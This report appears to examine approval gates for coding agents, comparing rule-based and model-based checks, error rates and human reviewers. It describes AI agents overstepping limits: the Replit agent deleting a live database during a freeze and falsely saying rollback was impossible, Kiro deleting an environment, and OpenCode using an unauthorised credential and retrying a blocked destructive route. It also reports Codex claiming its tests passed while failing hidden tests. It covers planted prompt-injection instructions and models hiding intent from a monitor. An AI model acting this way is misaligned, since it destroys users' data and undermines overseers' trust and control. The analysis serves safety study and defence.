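# Human-in-the-loop controls for coding agents: rule-based and risk-based gates

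## What a gate on a coding agent does, and the two kinds of gate

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and calls other tools over many steps to complete a software task. Examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Copilot cloud agent from GitHub. A user describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent works through it, sometimes for hours, on files and systems that other people may depend on. Some of its actions, such as editing a file under version control, are easy to undo, but others, such as deleting a database or sending a password to an outside server, are not.

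A gate is a check that runs before an agent's action takes effect and allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a person. "Human in the loop" usually means that a person makes the final decision on at least some actions. That person might be a developer who approves each command or one who hears only about the few that a program selects. The approver is whoever or whatever makes the decision at a gate, and in several current products this is a second language model.

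Gates differ from written instructions. Many teams keep a file of rules for the agent in the code repository, and the model reads it as part of its prompt. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) distinguishes the two by enforcement, since an agent may or may not follow the file, while a gate controls whether the action happens regardless of what the model has read.

### The agent's loop and the places for a gate

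A coding agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex. The harness, which is the program around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

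The model only produces text, so software has to execute the commands it requests. A gate *before a command* acts between the request and the execution, while the proposed action is still only data. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, describes how this works. Instead of executing the tool, the harness records an interruption and returns the interruption with a saved state of the run. The developer's application approves or rejects the pending call, and the run resumes from the saved state, so a review can take a day without any loss of work. If the approver is a person, they see a permission prompt, which is a request to approve or reject one proposed action. A gate in this position can inspect every action, but answering many prompts leads to approval fatigue, a decline in the approver's attention.

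A gate *at the sandbox's edge* deals with far fewer actions. A sandbox is an environment, enforced by the operating system or a container, that limits the files and networks an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. In the standard preset, Codex can read files, make edits and run commands inside the working directory without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. This gate therefore covers only what the sandbox covers. As Bolin notes, Codex sandboxes only its own shell tool. Tools that a user connects through MCP, a common protocol for linking agents to outside services, have to enforce their own restrictions. OpenAI partly closes this gap by always requiring approval when such a tool is labelled destructive,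 but this works only if the tool's maker has applied the label.

A gate can also come later, *before a merge*, which adds a change to the shared version of the code. GitHub lets Copilot cloud agent push only to its own branch or to the branch of a pull request (a proposed change, open for review) that someone has asked it to work on. The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull requests; a human must do both. Where a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count approval from the user who asked Copilot to do the work, so another person must review it.

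The last position is *before a deployment*, which puts the merged code onto the systems that customers use. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes protections that include named reviewers, a fixed delay, a restriction to certain branches, and a call to an outside system, such as one that monitors the health of the service. This gate applies whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

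These positions are not interchangeable. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds agents, distinguishes approval before execution from review after it, in which the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the work continues. A merge gate reviews the agent's edits after they are made. That suits edits, because a reviewer can reject them before they take effect. It cannot stop a command that deletes a production database, because such a command never passes through a pull request. In *Do you really need a human in every loop?*, Peles (2026) reports that half of the engineering leaders at a meetup said they gate only merges and pull requests. The meetup belonged to his employer, Port, which sells software for running such gates, so the figure is more an anecdote than a survey. But agents do now restart services and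 resolve incidents, and code review does not cover those actions.

### Rule-based and risk-based gates

A gate needs a way to identify actions that should not go ahead automatically. A rule-based gate tests a condition that someone wrote in advance, and it gives the same answer whenever the condition is met. For example, a rule might require approval for any deployment during the release freeze. The gate then checks only the date and the type of action.

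A risk-based gate estimates how harmful a particular action is in its context and acts on that estimate, which usually comes from a language model. Suppose an agent proposes changing a few lines in a service that many other services depend on. The change is small and no rule covers it, but it is risky because of its blast radius, meaning how many systems, files or people an action can affect if it goes wrong. A risk-based gate traces the dependencies, scores the risk, and sends the change to a person if the score exceeds the team's threshold.

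The kind of gate and the kind of approver are separate choices. During the release freeze, a rule requires a person's approval for the deployment, but the person who approves or refuses it uses judgment. A risk-based gate can block an action without involving anyone.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model-based gate built at OpenAI that "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems. A rule is predictable, and anyone can read it afterwards to see why an action went through, but it covers only the cases its author thought of. A model can weigh an action that nobody anticipated, though no one can be certain beforehand what it will decide.

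To choose between the two, Peles proposes asking whether the decision is a lookup or a judgment. If a team can state the trigger as a condition that is right every time, it should write a rule, even a detailed one. If the decision means weighing signals that nobody could list in full, it should let a model score the action. By this test, lookups include a deployment to a top-tier service, a deployment during a freeze and any action that touches customer data. Judgments include the reach of a change across a dependency graph and a deployment that looks normal but is unusual for that service. The wording dates from July 2026 and comes from a vendor whose product offers both kinds of gate. Peles gives no measurements showing that teams who sort their actions this way have fewer accidents.

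The test is sound for thinking about a single decision, but the boundary between lookups and judgments is less fixed than it suggests. A team with a reliable count of dependents could write the rule "any change to a service with more than twenty dependents needs approval", which would turn the example of the small change into a lookup. Some lookups also depend on an earlier judgment. One of Peles's rules lets an agent act alone on low-severity incidents in non-critical services, but he also lists deciding an incident's severity as a judgment. The rule is deterministic, but its answer is only as good as the assessment a person or model made when filling in the severity field.

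### Why an agent's action may be dangerous

What a gate has to detect depends on how dangerous actions arise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a risk-based gate, includes four causes of such actions in its threat model.

- *Overeagerness.* The agent is working on the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. It uses a credential it happened to find, or deletes something that was in the way.
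- *Honest mistake.* The agent gets the blast radius wrong, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy or another person's branch as its own.
- *Injected instructions.* An attacker has planted text in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent carries out the attacker's task in place of the user's. The usual term is prompt injection.
- *A misaligned model.* The agent pursues a goal of its own.

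Anthropic's internal incident log includes cases of overeagerness. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a repository, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. Rules have difficulty with such cases because the same command may be exactly what another user asked for, and a fixed pattern contains no information about what this user authorised. Honest mistakes seem easier to catch when the fact the agent is missing is recorded somewhere. For example, a gate can look up who owns a branch instead of relying on the agent's belief about it. For injected instructions, a rule that limits which network addresses the agent can reach applies no matter how persuasive the planted text is.

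When Anthropic introduced the gate, it wrote that it did not see the fourth cause in practice. It tuned the gate for overeagerness and honest mistakes, and argued that blocking the action is the right defence in all four cases. That is true if the gate recognises the action as dangerous, which is harder when the model is working against the gate. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that strategically hides its intent may submit a request that looks benign, and they do not offer their own gate as protection against this.

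### Catch rates, false alarms and rare events

Two rates measure how well a gate separates dangerous actions from harmless ones. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions the gate stops, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Instead of the catch rate, some sources give the false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that get through. A false-negative rate of 17% is a catch rate of 83%.

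The share of stops that catch a real danger depends on how common dangerous actions are, as well as on the gate's catch rate and false-positive rate. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and its gate has a catch rate of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the figures Anthropic measured for its own gate. The gate stops about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so about one in six of its 48 stops catches a real danger. The other 2 dangerous actions go through.

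In general, if *p* is the proportion of actions that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of stops that are real dangers is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With *c* and *f* held at the same values, the result swings widely with *p*:

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Real dangers among the stops |
|---|---|---|---|
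| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | about 1 in 49 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | about 1 in 6 |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | about 2 in 3 |

The false alarms hardly change from row to row, because nearly all actions are harmless in every row. So when an agent behaves better, each stop is less informative, and the person reviewing the stops will find most of them groundless. This affects attention the same way permission prompts already do. Users approve 97% of those prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

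Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A hypothetical stricter setting of the same gate catches 95% of dangerous actions and stops 5% of harmless ones. In the middle row, it would let through one dangerous action every two batches instead of roughly two per batch, but it would also stop some 500 harmless actions per batch. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on how much harm a missed action does, which neither rate measures. If a team's agents take 10,000 actions a day and one in a thousand is dangerous, about 12 dangerous actions a week would pass the original gate. The team can accept that if they are messy but recoverable edits. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

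Rule-based gates are consistent, but they can make the same mistake every time. They have error rates too, although vendors seldom describe them that way. A release freeze blocks harmless deployments along with harmful ones, and it does nothing to stop a harmful deployment the week before.

### What makes a gate trustworthy

People can rely on a gate if the agent cannot skip it, they can reconstruct its decisions, they know its error rates, and it fails closed. A gate that fails closed blocks the action or asks a person when it lacks information or breaks down.

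Whether an agent can skip a gate depends largely on where the gate is. OpenAI cautions that in its developer kit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. It advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect. The gate's settings also need protection. Codex's default sandbox lets the agent write to the project but not to the project's Codex folder. People can still switch gates off, and all four coding agents that Dhuri tested had a setting that disables permission prompts. By default, GitHub holds back the automated workflows that would run on Copilot's changes until a human approves them, because the workflows may have access to secrets. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets repository administrators drop this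 step to get faster feedback. Letting an administrator turn off a gate is a policy decision, but the off switch becomes a security weakness if the agent can reach it or if nobody remembers who used it.

A decision based on a model's judgment is harder to reconstruct than one based on a rule. For a rule, the text of the rule and the data it was applied to are enough. A model may score the same action differently on another day, so Peles asks for a trace of every decision, with the score and the context behind it. Codex can export a log of approval decisions that records whether the configuration or a user made each one. This export is off by default, so the log will help a team investigate an incident only if the team turned it on beforehand.

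A gate's error rates apply only to the kind of work used to measure them. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested Anthropic's gate on tasks that were deliberately vague about the scope or risk of what the user wanted. The gate missed 81% of dangerous actions, while Anthropic had reported 17%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and do not consider the results contradictory. Their figure may be the better guide for a team that gives its agents loosely worded instructions. At that rate, the gate in the worked example would stop 2 out of 10 dangerous actions instead of 8.

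Failing closed is the simplest of these properties to specify. OpenAI's Codex treats a request as refused if the model reviewing it crashes or returns an answer that the software cannot parse, and it does not run an action whose review times out. Peles applies the same principle to uncertainty, saying that an action should go to a human reviewer when the model is unsure or has little context. Rule-based gates can also fail closed. If a rule requires approval for top-tier services and nobody has entered a service's tier, the gate asks a person. This causes delays, and when no reviewer is awake at night, the work stops until morning.

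## Two production failures and a test of written instructions

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building apps from plain-language descriptions, deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was allowed to change the software. In December 2025, a customer tool at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, went down for about 13 hours, reportedly after an agent deleted the environment it was working on. On Replit, the user's written instructions were the only safeguard. AWS had approval steps, but the account of the engineer involved had wider permissions than Amazon expected.

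Both cases depend on the difference between an instruction, which works only by changing what the model outputs, and a rule that software outside the model enforces. If the model outputs a forbidden command and the command runs, the prohibition was only an instruction. "Never touch the production database" is an instruction whether it appears in a chat message or in a file at the top of the repository. Denying a database account permission to delete tables creates an enforced rule.

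### The Replit deletion

The customer was Jason Lemkin, a venture capital investor who was building a commercial app for SaaStr, the business community he founded. He was vibe coding, which means telling an agent in ordinary language what to build and letting it write the code. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he spent 100 hours with the agent and began posting about it on 13 July, his fourth day. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the entire database.

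By then Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent many times to make no changes. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters in its own account. Under a further directive, the agent had to show him all proposed changes before implementing them, as SFist (2025) reported from his screenshots. The agent kept changing code during the freeze. After some of its database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands against the live data. The database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to the agent's own admission, which Tom's Hardware reported. SaaStr later repeated those counts.

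The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that the rollback did work, while Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. SaaStr attributes the wrong answer to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation, which The Stack noted did cover rolling back database changes. Lemkin nearly lost the data a second time, since a user who believed the agent would have stopped looking for a way to recover it.

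Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which he said "should never be possible". NDTV reported that he also promised a refund and a postmortem. Most of the other details rest on Lemkin's account. The Stack noted that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" may overstate the project's status. The explanation that the agent "panicked" deserves even less weight, because it comes from the agent's messages after the event. A model's explanation of its earlier output is only more output, and this model had just been wrong about the rollback.

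According to SaaStr, enforcing a true code freeze was impossible within Replit's architecture. The freeze was therefore only an instruction, and Lemkin had no setting that would have made the platform refuse the agent's edits. The directive to show changes first had the same weakness, because it described a permission prompt but let the agent decide when to show one.

Repeating such an instruction may make violations rarer, but a long session offers many chances for one. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking an instruction each time doing so would help with the task. If these occasions are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *n* occasions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10% after 100 occasions and 63% after 1,000. The 1-in-1,000 rate is invented, and nobody has measured the real one for Lemkin's agent, but the example shows why a low rate per occasion is poor protection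 for something that a single command can destroy.

Even an enforced code freeze might not have saved the data, because it stops file edits and new deployments but not commands sent straight to the database. The loss also happened because the agent had access to live data. Replit apps had until then used one database for both development and live customer data, according to a company blog post that PulseAugur quotes. SaaStr admits that it never imagined the two shared a database. Any command the agent ran while testing could therefore affect live records.

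Replit's main repair addressed this second cause. Masad announced automatic separation of the development and production databases, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported the feature in beta. By default, the agent now works only in the development environment. According to Replit's documentation, the two databases also run on different infrastructure. Production runs on Neon, and development has run on Replit's own systems since 4 December 2025. This separation is an enforced rule by the test above, because the same deletion command from an agent confined to development would destroy only test data. Publishing an update is still a route to the live data. The same documentation warns that publishing database changes can require careful planning to avoid downtime or data loss, so the user's decision to publish is now an important gate.

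Other changes made recovery easier. SaaStr describes a one-click restore, and Replit (2025) announced in its 1 August changelog that the agent could now access the company's documentation. The freeze got a weaker remedy, a new Plan Mode that lets users discuss ideas with the agent without changing the code. SaaStr doubted that this would truly enforce a freeze. A freeze has to hold even when somebody switches back to Build mode, the default, and asks for a small fix.

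### The Kiro outage at AWS

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon uses internally and sells to customers. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The report cited four people familiar with the matter. Amazon disputed it in replies to the newspaper and then in a public statement, a step GeekWire called unusual. The table compares the two accounts.

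| Point | Financial Times, from its sources | Amazon, in its statement and replies to the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | A "brief" interruption, with no duration given |
| What happened | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | A misconfigured role caused the problem; no mention of the deletion |
| Reach | One system, which customers use to explore their AWS costs | AWS Cost Explorer in one of 39 regions; no customer inquiries |
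| Approval | The engineers did not require a second person's approval, as they normally would | Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, which made the outage "entirely foreseeable" | User error, which could occur with any developer tool or manual action |
| A second outage involving an AI tool | Yes, with Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant | No effect on a customer-facing AWS service; later, "entirely false" that a second event affected AWS |

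The accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon has not denied the deletion in these replies, and the newspaper did not claim that Kiro broke through an access control. The last row can also be reconciled if the second incident hit a system outside AWS, since Amazon referred to "both instances" in its first reply. In both accounts, an agent acted through an engineer's permissions, which were too broad. The two sides dispute whether to call that an AI failure.

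Amazon's argument is sound as far as access control goes. If a role allows deletion of a production environment, a person or an ordinary script can delete it as easily as an agent can. But an accident also requires someone or something to use that permission. An engineer may hold an excessive permission for years without considering a deletion, whereas an agent looking for the shortest way to fix a fault may try it the first time. Amazon told the newspaper it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools. Neither side offered error rates for people and agents doing comparable work, so that claim remains untested.

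Two approval steps failed to stop the deletion. Kiro's permission prompt goes to the engineer using it, and AWS normally also requires a second person to approve such changes. Amazon attributes the incident to broad permissions. That explains the missing second approval if the engineer's role was exempt from the requirement, but it doesn't explain why the prompt failed. The engineer may have approved the deletion or switched the prompts off, and Amazon has not said which. The two possibilities need different fixes, because in the first a person reviewed the action and misjudged it, while in the second nobody reviewed it.

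Permissions matter in both failures. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. An agent set up this way inherits any mistake in the operator's access, and only a prompt is left to stop a bad action. If the agent had had a separate role without the right to delete production environments, the command would have failed even if the engineer had approved it. Replit's separate databases work on the same principle.

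Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access and training staff. The review requirement is a rule-based gate with a human approver, and it applies to anyone seeking production access, whether or not an agent is involved. It would be a sensible fix under either account of the cause.

A later dispute shows how much the wording of such a condition matters. In March 2026 Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) described a briefing note at Amazon's retail business, a separate part of the company. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents with a high blast radius. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reported that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting the note was written for. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its systems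 had let a user error spread further than it should have. If that is right, a sign-off that applies only to AI-assisted changes tests for the wrong property. It would require a senior engineer to review a harmless edit that an agent helped write, but not a dangerous one that a person wrote alone. A condition based on how far a change can spread would catch far-reaching edits whether or not an agent helped write them.

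### An experiment with a rules file

Incidents cannot show how often agents follow written instructions, because cases where they do rarely make the news. Dhuri tried to measure this in the study that produced the phrase *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. Dhuri preregistered the experiment, depositing the hypotheses and analysis code before running any agent.

Dhuri tested four agents: Claude Code, the command-line version of Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. They worked on up to 20 small repositories, each with a three-step programming task. Each agent worked under three conditions: no file, a 278-word rules file, and a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rule. Dhuri switched off the vendors' permission prompts so they could not affect the result. He scored the work with tests that the agents could not read and server logs that they could not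 change.

Three of the agents also met four boundaries. Gemini CLI missed this part because its prepaid credit ran out. For these runs the rules file carried one extra rule for the boundary in question, which brought it to roughly 300 words. The boundaries were:

- a service that refuses the agent's request, next to an older route marked "do not use" that would complete the job;
- an expired credential, next to a more powerful one that the task does not need and a route that destroys data;
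- a planted instruction to send the agent's access token to another address;
- a recommendation to install an invented software package.

For the first three boundaries, Dhuri placed a gate between the agent and a mock service. The gate used no model. It compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden requests, blocked any match and logged the attempt. The package boundary had no gate. In each condition, three agents each ran once on each of five repositories, for a total of 15 runs per boundary.

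| Boundary | No file | Rules file | Neutral file, never gated | Crossings with the neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused service | 1 attempt, blocked | 0 attempts | 1 run reached the service | 1 |
| Destructive route | 0 attempts | 1 attempt, blocked | 3 runs reached the service | 0 |
| Planted instruction | 2 attempts, blocked | 1 attempt, blocked | 3 runs reached the service | 2 |
| Invented package | 0 (no gate) | 0 (no gate) | 1 run added the package | 1 |

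Only OpenCode tried to cross a boundary in the gated steps. It did so in 5 of the 90 steps, and the gate blocked all 11 of its requests. Without the gate, 4 of the 60 runs with the neutral file crossed a boundary, two by Codex and two by OpenCode. A run counted as a crossing if the forbidden action succeeded or the agent gave the token away. Forbidden requests reached the mock service more often, in 7 of 45 runs, but the service refused them in three of those runs.

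The gate had a perfect record, but Dhuri built the boundaries and wrote the same boundaries into the gate's list, so it could hardly miss. The runs do show that a block holds when an agent keeps trying. In one run OpenCode sent seven requests to the destructive route, using different request types and more than one credential, and none got through. An instruction would have had to work all seven times. As Dhuri also cautions, the record doesn't measure how often the gate would catch dangerous actions in general, because an action that nobody had listed would have passed unnoticed. A team at AWS could easily have listed the deletion of a production environment, but Lemkin would have had more trouble writing such a list, since he did not know that his test database was also his live one.

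The figures also don't show that the gate changed how the agents behaved. The apparent difference in rate between five attempts in 90 steps and seven arrivals in 45 runs isn't evidence of a change, because the counts describe the same event only up to the first forbidden request. After that, an agent with a gate receives a message saying that the gate has blocked it and may give up or try again, while an agent without one carries on.

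A mistake in Dhuri's script left open the main question about instructions, which is how often the rules file alone would keep an agent from crossing a boundary. He had planned to run the agents with and without the rules file, both behind the gate and without it. At the three boundaries that had a gate, the script ran both conditions only behind the gate, and the ungated runs all used the neutral file. The attempts can't answer the question either. Agents tried to cross in three of 45 runs without the rules file and two of 45 with it, which is no evidence of a difference in either direction. With 15 runs per condition, even zero crossings is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%, and Dhuri had ruled in advance that fewer than 20 runs would support no verdict.

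The study as a whole has other limits. One person wrote the rules file, the tasks, the tests and the gate. He also scored the agents' messages by himself, though in the first pass he did not know which condition each message came from. The applications had only about 60 to 125 lines of code, and each agent ran once per combination. The work is a preprint, but Dhuri found the script error himself and published the full records, so other researchers can check his counts.

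Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests with no rules file and 67.7% with the file, while the other three agents moved by less than 2.5 points. The drop for Codex is much larger than the boundary counts. The file told agents to do exactly what each task asked and to require an idempotency key on any operation that a caller might retry. This key is a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. Codex applied the second instruction broadly rather than disobeying it, and required the key on routes where the task had not mentioned one. The hidden tests never sent a key, so they failed.

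That reading was defensible. The file also had a line telling agents to choose the strictest reading when a requirement was ambiguous, and Dhuri admits that the clash between the two lines was his oversight. A better-written file might not have hurt Codex's results, and Codex passed every test with the neutral file. Still, four agents read the same sentence and one of them built something different. An enforced rule can also be badly written, but it applies the same way to every agent, so a team can find the mistake once and correct it.

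The failures were also hard to see from Codex's reports. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported in its final message that the work was finished and the tests passed, although the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, because it had written tests that matched its own reading. It mentioned the added requirement in its messages but not that the requirement went beyond the task. A person at a merge gate who relied on such a summary would have had little reason to reject the change.

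Written instructions can still help, and the strongest evidence came from OpenCode. In all five of its runs at the destructive boundary without the rules file, OpenCode used the powerful credential it had found, and the credential reached the service. With a rule against using credentials it had not been given, the credential never reached the service, although OpenCode tried to use it in one run and the gate blocked the request. Five runs are too few to settle the matter, but other work points the same way. Dhuri cites a study by Xu and Wu in which agents followed the existing code over an outdated instruction file in 4.2% of choices, and in 91.4% after one sentence was added. Such a sentence is worth writing, although about one choice in twelve still went the other way.

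A team can also turn some of its instructions into enforced rules. ContextCov, a system by Sharma that Dhuri also cites, converts a repository's rules file into checks that run outside the model. Agents followed the rules 88.3% of the time with those checks and 67.0% of the time when the same rules were only in the prompt. A rule such as "never delete a production table" is far easier to turn into a check than "do not invent scope", which someone still has to judge.

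## People as approvers: a test with 1,053 participants

In the Kiro outage, a permission prompt should have let an engineer review the deletion before it ran, but the deletion went ahead. Measuring how often people stop dangerous actions at a prompt requires planting dangerous requests and recording the answers. A single incident can't establish a rate, and dangerous requests are rare and unlabeled in ordinary usage records. Anthropic published such a test in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, would become the default on most Claude Code subscriptions.

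### The planted command

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, which contained none of their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran the dangerous command.

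The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode stopped it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
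| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error on the testers' figure is about two percentage points either way.

If the testers had checked every action in addition to auto mode, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, six more than auto mode alone. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have stopped 13.6% of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 16. They stopped 6, so the commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. Someone who reviews three requests a day, rather than every action, might do much better, but the experiment had no such group.

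Anthropic did not publish a false-positive rate for the testers, but ordinary use gives a rough upper limit. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, and some of those rejections are surely right, so their false-positive rate cannot be much above 3%. Unusual leniency towards harmless commands therefore probably does not explain the testers' low catch rate. Auto mode had an even lower false-positive rate of 0.4% in an earlier measurement on different data.

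### Fatigue and comprehension

The results are consistent with approval fatigue, the usual explanation for poor human review. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

But even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had kept stopping commands at the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143. By that estimate, the decline within a session accounts for about 36 of the 910 dangerous commands they approved, or 4%, so shorter sessions would not have prevented most of those approvals.

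The estimate is rough. Anthropic did not say how many prompts count as "early", or whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. Testers who completed 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Some testers may also have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their own work, so the 17% catch rate may be lower than a fully attentive reader's.

Another explanation is that people read the prompt but cannot tell what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, 158 of which described confirmed harm. In 31 of the reports, a prompt gave the user too little information to make a decision. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt displayed a line of shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the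 replacement and then searched the file for both words. The user had to work through the script to find out that it would only change one word. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run.

Such prompts are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, describes most production prompts as a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. Products do have better formats, but they use previews of the changed lines for file edits and plain-language plans for whole tasks, and neither for individual shell commands.

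A clearer prompt doesn't help a user who never sees it. User review contributed to 105 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, and in 80 of these the user had let actions run without approving each one. They attribute this to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Fatigue may therefore do more harm than the fall from 17% to 5% suggests, because tired users can turn the prompts off, and an experiment that counts answers to prompts leaves those users out. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

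Neither source shows how many of these people were tired, and skipping prompts can be reasonable in a disposable test environment. Public reports also give no accident rate, since people post about accidents such as a wiped drive but not about uneventful sessions.

### Approval rates in ordinary use

Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate in August, up from 93% in March. A high rate is partly correct, so it doesn't by itself show that users click carelessly. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Most of those requests are harmless. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. A reviewer who refused 3% of requests at random would have the same 97% approval rate as the real users but stop only 3% of the dangerous actions.

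An approval rate therefore cannot distinguish a good reviewer from a bad one, so the planted command is the better test. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less attentive, that the agent made fewer bad requests, or that the more cautious users moved to another mode.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse the agent. Plans come up less often than commands, describe the work in ordinary language and arrive before the work starts. Users can also compare a plan with what they wanted.

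Still, the 39% can't be read as a catch rate, because somebody who rejects a plan may only want a different design. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, but the answers are consistent with the rejected plans. People seem to notice more readily that an agent is doing the wrong job than that a particular command is unsafe.

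### How far the result carries

Anthropic sells the gate that did best in the comparison. It also commissioned the study and published the result in an announcement promoting auto mode, though an outside vendor recorded the testers' answers. The announcement does not list the commands, so readers cannot judge how visible the danger was.

The testers also had nothing to lose by approving a deletion, since the files belonged to the study, and as paid participants they had a reason to finish quickly. Both would make them look worse than developers protecting their own work. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, and nobody has measured which effect was larger.

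The commands may also have favoured the model. All were clearly dangerous, whereas many real accidents involve a command that is fine for one user and disastrous for another. Auto mode did far worse on the deliberately vague tasks that Ji and colleagues designed, and Anthropic's experiment did not measure how people would do on them.

Some evidence from users who had something at stake agrees with the experiment. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Harm that was as serious as deleting production data and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The sample also included only flagged sessions from people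 who had agreed to share their data.

People did better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands such as emails and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action themselves, another had a model review the actions, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

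The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions. Based on Yan's comparisons, the rate was roughly 60% when people had to review every action and roughly 54% when a model did the reviewing. The six-point gap between human and model review could easily be chance with groups of this size, and it is far smaller than the 75-point gap in Anthropic's experiment.

Several differences could explain the contrast. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, each describing the action, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a stream of ordinary ones. Yan also tested everyday errands and a different model reviewer, so the result does not overturn Anthropic's for coding. It does show that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on the share people can catch, and that the catch rate depends heavily on what they see and how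 often.

### How developers describe their own reviewing

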